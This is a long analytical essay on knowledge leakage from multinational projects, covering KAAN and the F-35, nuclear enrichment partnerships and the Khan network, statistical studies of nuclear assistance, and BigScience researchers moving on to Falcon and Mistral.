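The F-16's contribution to KAAN is the easiest to trace. TAI had built F-16s under licence, so its workforce already knew how to assemble a modern fighter, although licensed production does not teach a company how to design one from scratch. KAAN also uses the F110 engine, which powers F-16s. General Electric supplied KAAN's engines through TEI, a Turkish engine company in which it owns 46 percent.

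Turkey evidently knew that making F-35 parts had not taught TAI to design a stealth fighter, because it looked for designers abroad. In 2013 TAI arranged for the Swedish manufacturer Saab to help with the design, with an option to buy Saab's fighter design unit, according to Wikipedia's *TAI TF Kaan*. It later dropped the plan and chose Britain's BAE Systems in December 2015. The two companies signed a £100 million agreement in January 2017.

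RUSI expected BAE to contribute most to the airframe, the connection of sensors and weapons, and the aircraft's defensive systems. It also warned that American export rules could limit what BAE passed on. A EurAsian Times commentary in 2026 said that the airframe "was designed with BAE Systems". The article is a polemic against Turkish claims of independence, but this point is consistent with the contract. BAE had also developed and built major parts of the F-35, so some lessons from that aircraft could have reached Turkey through Britain, although the export rules were meant to prevent this.

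Evidence that KAAN drew directly on know-how from the F-35 is thin. RUSI thought TAI could manage a stealthy shape partly because it had American and Chinese aircraft as examples. Studying those does not require being a partner in the F-35 project. RUSI considered stealth coatings and the processing of sensor data much harder. OSW still finds KAAN significantly behind the F-35 in roughly these areas, and in its ability to share data in a network. One would expect this gap if the United States had successfully protected the valuable part of the F-35, but a newcomer would struggle in these areas anyway, so the gap does not prove that secrecy worked. It would be more conclusive to know which engineers, if any, moved from F-35 work to KAAN's design team, and what they did there.

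On present evidence, KAAN draws mostly on F-16 production, British design help and Turkey's own electronics industry, which had reportedly begun work on a radar for the aircraft by 2017. Work on the F-35 probably gave Turkish factories useful practice in making precision parts.

Even with KAAN, Turkey still depends on American suppliers. The proposed sale of more F110 engines passed a congressional review on 10 July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *KAAN’s new fighter prototype clears key test*. Philenews' *F-35 στην Τουρκία* valued the sale at $700 million and reported that a member of Congress had tried to block it. TEI is developing a Turkish engine, but OSW does not expect it to be fully integrated until around 2032. The second prototype, which TAI had hoped to complete by the end of 2025, had its first taxi test in July 2026. Meanwhile, Turkey is buying 20 Eurofighters from Britain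 in a $10.7 billion deal and still wants 40 F-35s.

### What withholding achieved and what it cost

Withholding the technology seems to have prevented leaks, as intended. As the Washington Institute points out, Eurodif did not create the proliferation risk that Urenco did. France still buys its centrifuges from ETC, and KAAN is weakest where the F-35 is most advanced. Secrecy also let the supplier end a partnership without leaving much know-how behind. When the United States expelled Turkey, it had to find other firms to make the parts but did not have to worry that Turkey would build its own F-35s.

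Withholding the core technology did not stop determined partners from going elsewhere. Iran bought centrifuge technology from Khan, and Turkey hired BAE. Withholding may still have been worthwhile for the supplier, since its own secrets did not help the rival programme. But it was not enough to prevent such a programme altogether, as Western governments wanted to do with Iran's.

Withholding the technology damaged some partners' trust far more than others'. France received centrifuges from a competitor without access to their design, and later returned for more. It owned half of the supplier, had a treaty right to the machines it needed and could veto decisions by the supervising committee. Iran, which received no fuel, had only a small indirect share and a contract that its partner could declare expired. Neither country had the design, so lack of access to the technology cannot by itself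 explain why one partnership lasted and the other failed.

Politics also explains much of the difference. France was an ally of Urenco's governments, while Iran had gone through a revolution and Turkey had bought Russian weapons despite American warnings. If a consortium had shared all its technology with Iran in the 1970s, the revolution would have put far more of that technology at risk.

Even so, the memory of Eurodif made Iran harder to persuade when later offers came. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and take a share in a joint plant in Russia. Arms Control Today suggested that Iran's experience with Eurodif lay behind its reluctance, and Iran cited the refusal of fuel as proof that it could not rely on foreign suppliers. Iran's government had other reasons to want enrichment, but France's refusal gave it a convenient argument.

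## What studies of many countries and firms find

Britain, France and Pakistan each built a bomb with the help of people who had worked in another country's programme. These cases cannot show how much such help matters in general, because each state might have succeeded without it and other states had similar help and failed. Researchers have therefore compared larger numbers of countries and, outside the nuclear field, companies. They disagree, partly because they counted different things as help. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because states that want a bomb seek help.

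### Building centrifuges without help

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge. Kemp and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that other governments can control. By his count, 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with very modest staff and technical means, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported. Kemp thinks technology held countries back at first, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools improved.

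His evidence includes studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes several of the American ones. Around 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to build centrifuges and find out how easily other countries could do the same. A team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and had a working cascade within 15 months. But they drew on the Soviet design that Gernot Zippe had brought to the University of Virginia, so they already knew that it worked.

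In 1964 Union Carbide also estimated how much time a country would save in building a centrifuge plant if it had some technical knowledge of American work. It thought a highly industrial country would need eight years on its own, or five with that knowledge. A country with limited industry would need about nine years on its own, or seven with that knowledge. The company thought a non-industrial country could not build a plant on its own, but might take about nine years with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work.

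On these figures, know-how saved two or three years for a country that could have built the plant anyway. But the figures are rough forecasts by engineers. In 1960 the same company had said that a highly industrial country needed only five years, so its estimate changed in four years by as much as the time know-how was supposed to save.

Kemp's study covers only countries that had centrifuge programmes, a weakness it shares with Carrigan's research on where bomb programmes found their staff. Countries that never tried may have had good technical reasons for not trying, so Kemp's claim about nearly all states goes beyond his sample. It is also hard to say that a country had no foreign help when useful information, such as Zippe's 1960 report, was in circulation. Developing a basic centrifuge is also not the same as building a bomb. According to MIT News, Italy and Sweden both developed the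 machine independently and went no further.

### Pakistan, Iran and Libya

Pakistan, Iran and Libya all worked with centrifuges descended from the ones Khan had studied in the Netherlands. Their results were very different, even though countries that received designs and parts should have succeeded quickly if most countries can build a centrifuge alone.

| Country | First help | Result |
|---|---|---|
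| Pakistan | Khan's return, December 1975 | First enriched uranium in April 1978, enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s |
| Iran | Designs and sample machines, 1987 | Enriching to reactor grade in 2006 |
| Libya | Complete machines, 1997 | Gave up its programme in December 2003 |

*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Iran's first purchase from Khan's network let it skip many difficult research steps. In the mid-1990s Iran received two containers of P-1 centrifuges that Pakistan no longer wanted, and then drawings of the more advanced P-2. Iran told inspectors that its officials met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. It still took almost two decades to get from the first designs to the enrichment of 2006. Slow learning does not explain all of that time, since Iran was at war until 1988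 and had to work in secret, and negotiations with European governments held up its programme after 2003.

Libya ordered far more. It bought 20 assembled P-1 machines in 1997 and about 200 more later, then asked for 10,000 P-2 machines, which would have required about a million components. The network also agreed to equip a workshop where Libya could make its own parts, and trained some Libyans. By the time the programme ended, Libya had received many P-2 parts but none of the steel rotor tubes, the part that spins. Libya also had documents for a Chinese bomb design, including nearly all the drawings. It said it had not acted on them or checked whether they were any good.

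Khan blamed his customers, saying that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, quotes the remark and largely agrees, though he also blames what Khan sold them. The plans Khan took from Europe were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen a particular material or tolerance. The design was also demanding because its rotor consisted of several tubes joined by flexible bellows and had to pass through speeds at which it vibrated dangerously, whereas a simpler centrifuge has one short tube that stays below those speeds.

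Pakistan had planned to build a simpler centrifuge before it adopted Khan's design. Montgomery reports Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete this design, whereas countries developing the simpler type on their own took two years on average. This suggests that the leaked design may have delayed Pakistan. Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges through Khan's network a success for non-proliferation, because the designs slowed his customers and the purchases exposed them to foreign intelligence services.

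The comparison between six years and two needs some caution because the two-year average comes from an easier machine, and perhaps partly from countries with much stronger industry. Albright and Hinderstein think that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges at all without extensive foreign help. Pakistan also had its first enriched uranium well before the design was complete. Khan's list of suppliers probably helped more reliably than his drawings, since Pakistan would have needed foreign parts for either machine.

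Pakistan also had Khan, who had seen a working plant and spent years running its programme, while Iran and Libya had drawings, occasional meetings and some training. But Libya gave up after only six years, and at a similar point Pakistan did not have enough material for a bomb either. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s if nobody had exposed the network. North Korea, another of Khan's customers, chose the better P-2 design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that date forward.

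### Management as an explanation

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, offered a different explanation of such gaps in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). By his count, successful nuclear weapons projects launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those launched later took about seventeen, although the technology was by then older and better known. Hymans attributed the slowdown to management. He argued that scientists and engineers work well when leaders respect their professional judgement, but that in many later projects, rulers without strong state institutions interfered in technical work and tried to get results through fear or favours.

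Kemp told MIT News that knowing how to run a research and development programme is one part that remains hard, and that Libya and possibly Iraq seemed to have failed for such reasons. Montgomery cites several scholars, including Hymans, who found that personal dictatorships often seek nuclear weapons but succeed less often than other states. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as something to bargain with, in which case better managers would have made little difference.

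Pakistan fits the argument less well. Competition between its plutonium and enrichment programmes did harm, and hardly anyone supervised Khan, yet the country got the bomb. One could reply that Bhutto at least left the technical work to technical people when he gave Khan an independent laboratory. But a theory that can explain both success and failure in this way is hard to test, especially since historians tend to notice bad management after a project has failed.

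Hymans's averages are also based on few cases, with only three successes among the later projects. Exporting countries tightened their rules over the same period, which would have slowed even a well-run programme. Still, management explains why Libya could own nearly complete drawings of a bomb and do nothing with them, which access to designs does not explain. Know-how from abroad is more useful to an organisation that can already do its own research.

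### Does foreign help lead to a bomb?

Other researchers have tried to measure the effect of foreign help statistically. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) used yearly records of 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig counted help as "sensitive" if a state received a weapon design, a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or assistance in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Twelve countries received sensitive help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons in those years.

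Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country without the bomb is to get it in a given year. Allowing for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances and a few other factors, he found that sensitive help raised this risk by 711 percent, or about eightfold. The estimate is imprecise because so few countries have ever built a bomb, and his reported margin of error runs from about twice the risk to 28 times. Industrial capacity had an even larger effect, raising the risk roughly thirtyfold.

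The help often included training or on-site work by the supplier's experts. France built a reactor and a reprocessing plant for Israel at Dimona and gave it a weapon design. It also trained Israeli scientists in France and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958 and assembled its first weapon in 1967. China sent technicians to Pakistan with its enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and they stayed until the plant worked. Kroenig expected tacit knowledge of this kind to be one of the main benefits, but his estimate cannot isolate its effect because the same countries also received equipment, designs or material.

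Kroenig's measure records only whether a country received help, not how much, so Taiwan, which received a little help with reprocessing, counts the same as Israel. He cites Egypt as a country that never got a bomb because it could not find a substantial supplier, but he also lists it as receiving French help from 1980.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied much more ordinary help, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. He singled out the training of nuclear scientists as a form of help that looks harmless but raises the risk. This is the closest that statistical work on nuclear weapons comes to the training Eurochemic gave at Mol, and it implies that even a purely civilian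 project might help a member towards a bomb.

A signed agreement, though, is a poor guide to what anyone learned. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that more than twenty countries in a later version of Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller therefore counted only countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction, and found 28 that never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five countries had an energy programme before they began a weapons programme, and of those, only Argentina already had a reactor running. Historians dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

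Miller then compared countries' yearly risk of starting a weapons programme from 1954 to 2000. It was 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor running or under construction and 0.20 percent for the others. The first figure represents only about four countries starting a programme in almost fifty years. Most of the difference disappeared when Miller allowed for wealth and industry. He ran nine versions of the analysis and could not distinguish the effect of an energy programme from zero in any of them. The estimate was slightly negative in seven.

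Energy programmes did not make success much more likely either. Of nine countries that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme, four acquired them, compared with three of the eight that had none. Miller's explanation is that a country building power stations learns useful skills, but also attracts foreign attention and has more to lose from sanctions. In declassified assessments, American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programmes in 15 percent of cases when the country had an energy programme, and in 52 percent when it did not. These figures may be unrepresentative, since officials choose which assessments to release. Countries with energy programmes were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year.

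Miller admits that any effect would be hard to detect in his sample because new weapons programmes and nuclear energy programmes are both rare. His results are stronger evidence against energy programmes commonly leading to nuclear weapons than against a modest effect.

Miller and Fuhrmann also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they studied different things. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and training, saying that a test of nuclear know-how in general would be almost circular, as nobody can build a bomb without some. He therefore records South Africa as a country that began its weapons programme before it started building power reactors, which counts against the idea that energy programmes lead to weapons. But South Africa's future laboratory heads had trained at Argonne before the weapons programme began, and this is the kind of help Fuhrmann had in mind.

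### States that want weapons seek help

Kroenig and Fuhrmann both have to account for the possibility that countries wanted a bomb before they received foreign help. A government that has decided to build one will look abroad for reactors, training and reprocessing plants. If it later succeeds, the help will precede the bomb in the records even if it made no difference. Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, and Kroenig dates its first sensitive help, from France, to 1974.

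Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that states sign civilian nuclear agreements largely for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with a partner. Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive help to a country with which they share an enemy. Having an enemy also gives a country a reason to want a bomb. Wellerstein (2012) notes in a review of Kroenig's later book that France helped Israel partly because it regarded Egypt as a threat after Egypt's involvement in Algeria. Israel had its own reasons to fear Egypt, which would have existed without French help.

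Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching, which compares each recipient with a similar country that received nothing. Before matching, recipients were involved in a lasting military rivalry in 76 percent of observations, compared with 27 percent for the others. After matching, the two groups were almost the same, and the estimated effect of help rose to more than 1,200 percent. But matching can only use what the researcher has measured, so it could pair two countries with the same income and number of enemies even if only one had secretly decided to build a bomb.

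His other check is more informative. He repeated the analysis with only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, all of which presumably wanted a bomb to some degree. Sensitive help still raised the risk of acquiring one by 338 percent, to a little over four times the risk without help. That is about half the multiple he found for all countries, as one would expect if wanting a bomb explained part of the original result. With so few countries, the margin of error is again very wide, from almost no effect to 17 times the risk.

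Selection can also hide a real benefit. Montgomery notes that the states most eager for help are often the least able to use it. Libya wanted a complete centrifuge plant because it could not build one. If weak programmes buy help and strong ones do the work themselves, comparing them will understate how useful the help was. This may affect Kemp's comparison of Pakistan's six years with the two-year average for independent programmes. Nobody knows whether the two biases are similar in size, so we cannot tell from the statistics how much of Kroenig's effect is real.

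The same difficulty affects judgements about Pakistan's bomb. Kroenig reports a belief that Pakistan would have had great trouble designing its weapon without the Chinese plans, while Dennis thought the plans hardly changed Pakistan's pace. Deciding between these views would require knowing how Pakistan's designers would have done without the plans, and no large sample shows that.

### Patents and company alliances

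Company alliances are far more common than national bomb programmes, so researchers can compare hundreds of them. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, studied several hundred alliances from the mid-1980s and used patents to see whether partners had absorbed each other's technology. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. For each firm, they compared the share of these citations that went to its partner's patents before and after the alliance. They took a rise as a sign that the firm had moved closer to its partner's technology.

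Partners that set up a jointly owned company learned more from each other than partners that only signed a contract. In at least some alliances, firms also learned more if they could already understand and use outside knowledge, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Kemp and Hymans concluded something similar about states. But in a substantial number of alliances, the partners' technologies became less similar. One likely reason is specialisation, since a firm that can rely on its partner for one part of a product has less need to master that part itself.

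Pooled projects between states show both patterns. Urenco's members learned from each other's centrifuges, while Eurodif's European partners relied on France for their enrichment.

Patents record written knowledge better than tacit knowledge. They do not record what a technician has learned about balancing a rotor, and governments keep much of the most valuable nuclear technology secret. A citation may also come from a lawyer or patent examiner rather than an engineer who learned something. Firms choose partners whose technology already interests them, so some would have become more technologically similar without an alliance. The study also measured what passed between partners but provided little evidence about whether one later used it to compete with the other.

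### Staff who go home

None of this research follows people who leave a multinational project and join a national one. Kroenig excludes scientific exchanges from his definition of sensitive help. Wellerstein notes that this leaves out Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, even though the United States essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb. The French scientists who returned from Montreal are also missing. Kroenig lists only France and China as Pakistan's suppliers. Khan is absent from the record of how Pakistan got its first help because he worked for a subcontractor and no government had agreed to assist him. Kroenig's estimate of how much foreign help matters therefore omits three of the best-documented movements of nuclear know-how.

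Eurochemic is also missing, although it taught reprocessing to people from thirteen countries. France was already preparing a bomb when Eurochemic was founded. According to the classification Miller uses, none of the other twelve members went on to pursue one, although Sweden and Switzerland considered it. If Kroenig had counted all the members as recipients of sensitive help, the link between help and weapons would have looked much weaker. But most of the members were allies of the United States and had less reason to want a bomb, so their records don't show that the training was harmless.

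Studies that count only weapons programmes leave out civilian national projects, such as the WAK reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, which competed with a joint project. In a civilian partnership, know-how is more likely to leak into a member's rival civilian project like this one than into a weapons programme.

Personnel records would allow a more direct test, because it would track the people who carried the know-how. A historian with the names of Eurochemic's staff could find out where they worked next, then compare national plants that hired several of them with similar plants that hired none. The comparison would show whether the first group started up sooner or had fewer early breakdowns. The answer would still be rough, because Europe built only a handful of such plants.

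## From the BigScience model to Falcon and Mistral

AI researchers sign their papers, so the staff of a joint AI project are much easier to trace than Eurochemic's engineers. BigScience was an international research collaboration that began in January 2021, lasted a year and a half and trained a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Two of the people who designed BLOOM went on to help build Falcon in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and two more, probably three, joined the French company Mistral. All of these models are now far behind the leading models of 2026, including Falcon-180B, which its makers ranked among the three best in the world in 2023.

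### Who paid for BLOOM and who built it

BLOOM, the BigScience model, had 176 billion parameters, the internal values that are adjusted as a large language model learns to predict the next word of a text. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the two bodies behind the French research supercomputer Jean Zay. Companies were training most models of this size in private, and the founders wanted outside researchers to be able to build one and examine it.

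GENCI, the agency that had built the supercomputer, granted the project the chips and computing time needed to train a model. In the project's design study, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) planned BLOOM around a budget of a million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered to take part in BigScience, with the largest number from the United States. Akiki and colleagues traced actual contributions to 308 people in 38 countries. Participants formed 30 working groups, on subjects from engineering to law, and tried to make decisions by consensus.

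BigScience pooled researchers but not state money. France supplied the compute, the participants' employers presumably paid most of the salaries, and the project had no treaty or board of governments. As a research workshop, it fits the definition of a pooled project only loosely. It is still a useful case because it gave people from many countries experience in designing a very large model and left a public record of who they were.

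The project also gave away nearly everything it made. It released BLOOM with open weights, so anyone could download the parameters and run the model, under a licence that set some conditions on use. The design group published its trial models, its code and even the notes of its weekly meetings. The founders wanted others to learn from this material, so a team in Abu Dhabi or Paris that did so was hardly causing leakage in the strict sense. But the openness helps to isolate tacit knowledge. Because rivals could read the same papers and run the same code, a BigScience veteran could offer them only what had not been written down. Some knowledge probably had not been, since Akiki and colleagues found that live meetings were important for conveying more nuanced information, even though the project had tried to put written communication first.

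### Five names

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) lists 14 authors, two of whom, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, had also signed the BLOOM paper. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), which describes Mistral's Mixtral model, lists 26 authors. Three of their names, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, match names on the BLOOM paper. The same people appear in earlier work by the two teams: *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023), on Falcon's training text, and *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023), on a smaller Mistral model.

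| Paper on | Date | Authors | Also on the BLOOM paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon's training text | June 2023 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Falcon | November 2023 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Mixtral | January 2024 | 26 | 3 | 12% |

Falcon and Mixtral have 40 authors between them and none in common. Five of the 40 had worked on BLOOM. These five were a tiny fraction of the hundreds who contributed to BigScience, but all were among the design study's 19 authors, including four of its five lead authors and one of its two supervisors.

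Independent sources confirm the moves to Falcon. Launay and Hesslow took part in BigScience as employees of LightOn, a Paris company. Fortune (2024) reported that the two had worked together at an AI hardware start-up in Paris before joining the Falcon team at the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's short biography *Julien Launay*, he was at LightOn from 2019 to 2023 and worked for the institute from 2022 to 2023.

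Those dates overlap, and Penedo and his co-authors list five of the paper's nine authors, including Launay and Hesslow, as LightOn employees. The institute therefore seems to have brought in much of the French company's team, rather than just hiring two BigScience veterans. This is similar to how Turkey engaged BAE to help design KAAN.

The evidence for the moves to Mistral comes from the company's own papers. The design study places Le Scao and Saulnier at Hugging Face, and their names are unusual enough to make a mistake unlikely. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also lists both among the 19 core contributors to a later Mistral model. Thomas Wang is a much more common name. The Thomas Wang at Mistral is probably their former Hugging Face colleague, but nothing beyond the match confirms it.

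*Magistral* also lists Patrick von Platen, who had been in BLOOM's engineering group but was not listed on either of the earlier Mistral papers. Comparing two author lists can therefore miss people who arrived later, and it does not capture advice. Almazrouei and colleagues thank Wolf, Colin Raffel and Iz Beltagy for discussions, and all three had been major contributors to BLOOM.

### What reached Abu Dhabi

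The Falcon paper's list of contributions credits Launay, Hesslow and one other person with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Launay was also one of the project's three leaders.

Their experience of BigScience was narrower than this suggests. In its lists of working groups, the BLOOM paper puts both under architecture, and Launay also under the model's broader impacts. It lists neither under data or under engineering, the group that handled training on Jean Zay. They could have learned about those subjects from colleagues, since BigScience encouraged people to move between groups, but their recorded expertise was in design.

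The Falcon team retested BLOOM's method of telling a model the order of the words it reads, and chose a different one. BigScience had trained different versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and compared their average scores on 27 language tasks. ALiBi, which weakens the link between words that are far apart, scored 43.7 percent, while rotary embeddings scored 41.5 percent. BLOOM used ALiBi. The Falcon team began its own trials with ALiBi, then found that rotary embeddings did slightly better in small models and about as well in larger ones. It chose rotary embeddings because other large models used them and it could make them run fast enough. Most of the rest of Falcon's architecture followed PaLM, a Google model whose design was already public.

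The Falcon team also took from BigScience the view that changes to the architecture do less for a model's scores than the training text does. Almazrouei and colleagues cite BigScience's research for this claim, and they therefore chose an architecture that would run efficiently on the available chips. The design study's own scores do not clearly support the claim. Switching from rotary embeddings to ALiBi made about twice as much difference as switching from the worst English training text to the best. The Falcon team also tested its models in a similar way to BigScience. Both choices probably owe something to Launay and Hesslow, who co-wrote the study, though anyone could have read it.

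The two projects reached opposite conclusions about training text. BigScience assembled BLOOM's text from 498 datasets, and its design study recommended mixing web pages with carefully chosen sources. The evidence for this was thin, since a model trained on one such mixture, the Pile, scored 42.79 percent, against 42.77 for the better of two collections that used only web pages. Penedo and colleagues argued that web pages alone could do better if strictly filtered and deduplicated. In the Falcon team's tests, a model with three billion parameters scored 59.8 percent when trained on their web text and 57.9 when trained on the Pile.

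The Falcon team's method discarded nearly 90 percent of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and still left five trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Most of its steps came from published research. The team took its rules for discarding spam and repetitive pages from Gopher, a model from the British laboratory DeepMind, and its approach to duplicates from a 2022 paper. It added its own rules for deleting stray lines such as menu buttons, and applied the whole method on an unusually large scale. Launay and Hesslow may have learned from BigScience how much labour hand-picked sources require, but the alternative of filtering web pages did not come from that project.

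### Running a long training job

The most likely form of tacit knowledge in these projects is experience of keeping a large training run going. Falcon-180B used up to 4,096 A100 chips at once. A cluster of that size would have used BLOOM's entire compute budget of a million chip-hours in about ten days. It accumulates more than 11 chip-years of use every day, so hardware failures are routine.

Most of Falcon's failures came from faulty memory in the chips. Some produced no error code and showed up only as meaningless numbers in the calculation, so the team ran a set of large multiplications each time training started to find the bad machines. The model's error rate also sometimes jumped during training. When it did, the team went back to the last saved version and skipped the next billion tokens of text, as Google had done with PaLM. Ordinary web-based monitoring tools displayed only a sample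 of the measurements and could hide these jumps, so the team built its own.

People usually learn this sort of thing when a training run goes wrong, and the Falcon team may have learned some of it at LightOn rather than in BigScience. Launay and Hesslow were not in BigScience's engineering group, and Baptiste Pannier, the third person credited with Falcon's pretraining, is not on the BLOOM paper. According to a conference profile, *Baptiste Pannier*, he joined LightOn in 2021 to help expand its work on language models and became a key contributor to Falcon's training software. LightOn therefore had its own programme while BigScience was still under way.

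The training software shows how hard it is to distinguish know-how gained through personal contact from know-how gained by reading. A model of Falcon's size does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training work in several ways at once. They run copies of the model on different parts of the text, divide each layer among several chips, and give successive layers to different groups of chips. The Falcon team also divided the optimiser's data, the running record used to update the parameters, among the copies of the model so that none had to store all of it. This reduced the memory needed for one copy of Falcon-180B from 3,600 gigabytes to 765, or from 90 chips to 20.

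The team wrote the software itself but took both methods from papers published in 2020 and 2021. Deepak Narayanan and Samyam Rajbhandari, who were lead authors on those papers, were also in BLOOM's engineering group. Launay and Hesslow could have asked them questions in person, but a competent team with no link to BigScience could have worked from the papers.

BigScience also published some of the small discoveries that usually stay in people's heads. Its design group tested SwiGLU, an alternative to the standard function inside each layer, and found that it gave slightly better results but ran more slowly, so BLOOM used the standard function. The group later discovered that SwiGLU was slow mainly because they had made one part of the network 5,456 units wide, a number that did not divide evenly among the chip's processors. The cause was trivial, like the sweat that unbalanced Iran's centrifuges.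 But Le Scao and colleagues reported it in the design study and recommended SwiGLU for future models, so later teams could learn this without hiring a member of the group.

### What reached Mistral

Mistral recruited people who had been closer to BLOOM's training run. Le Scao and Wang were in the engineering group, and Saulnier had worked on the data, the architecture and the system that breaks text into tokens. Judging by these roles, the three had more of the experience a new company would need than the two who worked on Falcon.

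That experience is much harder to find in Mistral's models. Unlike BLOOM, Mixtral has eight separate blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. According to Jiang and colleagues, the arrangement resembles GShard, an earlier published design. Mixtral does use SwiGLU, as BigScience had recommended, but so did PaLM and Meta's Llama models.

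Language coverage is a more plausible connection. BLOOM covered 46 languages, and Mistral greatly increased the share of non-English text when it moved from Mistral 7B to Mixtral. In the company's own tests, Mixtral beat the largest Llama 2 model in French, German, Spanish and Italian. Saulnier's work on BLOOM's data would have been relevant. But a French company also had obvious commercial reasons to want a model that was good at European languages. The alphabetical author list does not show who did what.

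### Would they have built these models anyway?

Falcon would probably have existed without BigScience. Abu Dhabi could pay for thousands of chips, LightOn already had a team, and 12 of the 14 authors had not worked on BLOOM. Launay had been at LightOn since 2019, so he brought skills to BigScience as well as learning there. The same is likely true of the others, since people who join projects to build language models tend to know how already. Shared authorship is evidence that people moved between projects, but it cannot establish that the earlier project made the later one possible.

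BLOOM was also a poor example to follow. The Falcon paper cites it as a model that learned many languages and fell behind those that concentrated on one. BigScience's own trials had pointed to this problem. A small model's average English score was 41.7 percent when it was trained on English alone, but 38.6 percent when it was trained on 13 languages. The Falcon team trained mainly on English. It also used 3.5 trillion tokens for its largest model, more than ten times the usual amount for models of BLOOM's generation, because a 2022 DeepMind paper had shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. A participant in BigScience would have understood these weaknesses well, but outsiders could also read about them in publications by the project and its critics.

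Falcon's speed of development is the best argument that the team gained some benefit from experience at BigScience. The team began writing its software in August 2022, just after BigScience ended, started training in December and finished in the first half of 2023. BigScience had needed about a year and a half. A team that had recently designed one large model could be expected to design the next one faster. But Falcon's builders also had far more compute, worked for one institute instead of seeking consensus among volunteers, and could read everything BigScience had published. A fair comparison would need a similar team with the same money but no BigScience veterans, and there is no obvious candidate.

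The UAE did not keep the people it had brought in. In 2023 Launay, Hesslow and Pannier, the three credited with Falcon's pretraining, founded Adaptive ML, which Fortune described as based in Paris. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, who write a newsletter on French start-ups, name six founders. Of the other three, Alessandro Cappelli also co-wrote the Falcon paper, and its acknowledgements thank the remaining two. The institute kept the software, the data and whatever its remaining staff had learned. It had no claim on the founders comparable to Pakistan's on Khan or Britain's on Penney, who were both returning to their home countries.

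## The founders of Mistral and Cohere

The people who trained Falcon soon left Abu Dhabi to start a company in Paris. France and Canada have fared better with founders who came from American-owned laboratories. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Mistral now works with the French armed forces, and Canada is buying shares in Cohere.

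These founders left private employers, Google and Meta, neither of which was running a joint project with France or Canada. The two cases therefore show that people take know-how with them when they leave, but they are not evidence of leakage from shared projects. They also bear on how far experienced people can get with much less money and computing power than the laboratories where they learned their trade, a question any group of allies would face.

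### Mistral's first five months

Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix at Meta's AI research organisation, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Mensch co-wrote the 2022 DeepMind paper on model size and training text that also guided the Falcon team. At Meta's Paris laboratory, Lample and Lacroix helped to create LLaMA, a family of models that Meta described in February 2023. Meta took the DeepMind lesson further by training fairly small models on far more text than was usual, which made them good for their size and cheap to run.

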